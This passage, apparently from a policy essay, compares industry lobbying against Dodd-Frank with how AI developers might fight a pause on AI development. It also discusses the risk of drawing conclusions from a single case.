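Dodd-Frank let banks keep lending, trading and growing, and they made record profits under it. A pause would stop AI developers from building their next main product. They would have a much stronger reason to fight it than banks had to fight Dodd-Frank, and they could not adapt as easily as a bank that hires more compliance staff.

Bankers could also measure what the rules cost them, and could show legislators the salaries of compliance staff or the loans they said the rules had kept them from making. AI companies would have to estimate what they had lost on products that did not exist yet. Legislators could dismiss such estimates more easily, but the estimates would have no obvious upper limit.

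A halt is also easier to see than a capital ratio. If a company announced a much more capable model during a pause, journalists would know that it had either broken the law or received permission. Hardly anyone notices when a bank's required capital falls from 10% to 9.5%. This visibility helps the defenders of a complete halt, but it helps less if the pause depends on a technical limit. Raising a compute limit fivefold, as Congress did with the $50 billion threshold, would sound like a minor adjustment. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, that increase would allow the equivalent of about 19 months of algorithmic progress at once.

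AI companies have no exact equivalent of small-town banks. The leading labs employ relatively few people in a few cities, so they would need sympathetic allies, such as start-ups, universities or hospitals, to ask for the same change. A bill that exempted academic research and raised the limit for everyone else would repeat the 2018 bargain.

Finally, regulators can learn from a bank failure. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected all of its depositors and the economy kept growing. If loosening an AI pause led to a catastrophe, regulators might not get a later chance to tighten it.

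### The danger of choosing one case

Dodd-Frank is worse evidence of how often lobbying succeeds than the random sample that Baumgartner and colleagues drew, though it shows much more about how lobbying succeeds. It is a tempting example because people already know that Congress weakened it. Suppose industries fight 100 laws, and Congress weakens 30 of them for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Anyone who studies one of those 30 will find years of lobbying followed by a weaker law, and may conclude that the lobbying weakened it. They would find just as much lobbying if they studied one of the other 70.

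Comparing parts of Dodd-Frank reduces this problem, since they all came from the same crisis and faced the same industry. Congress weakened the $50 billion threshold, which even some of the lawmakers who wrote the act thought too low, and a swaps rule that the head of the Federal Reserve had doubts about. It left the clearing of derivatives and the living wills of the biggest banks in place, although those banks had far more money than the regional ones. This suggests that a provision with a visible flaw and sympathetic victims is easier to weaken than one that merely costs rich companies a lot. But these are only a handful of provisions, and banks may have fought less hard over the ones that survived.
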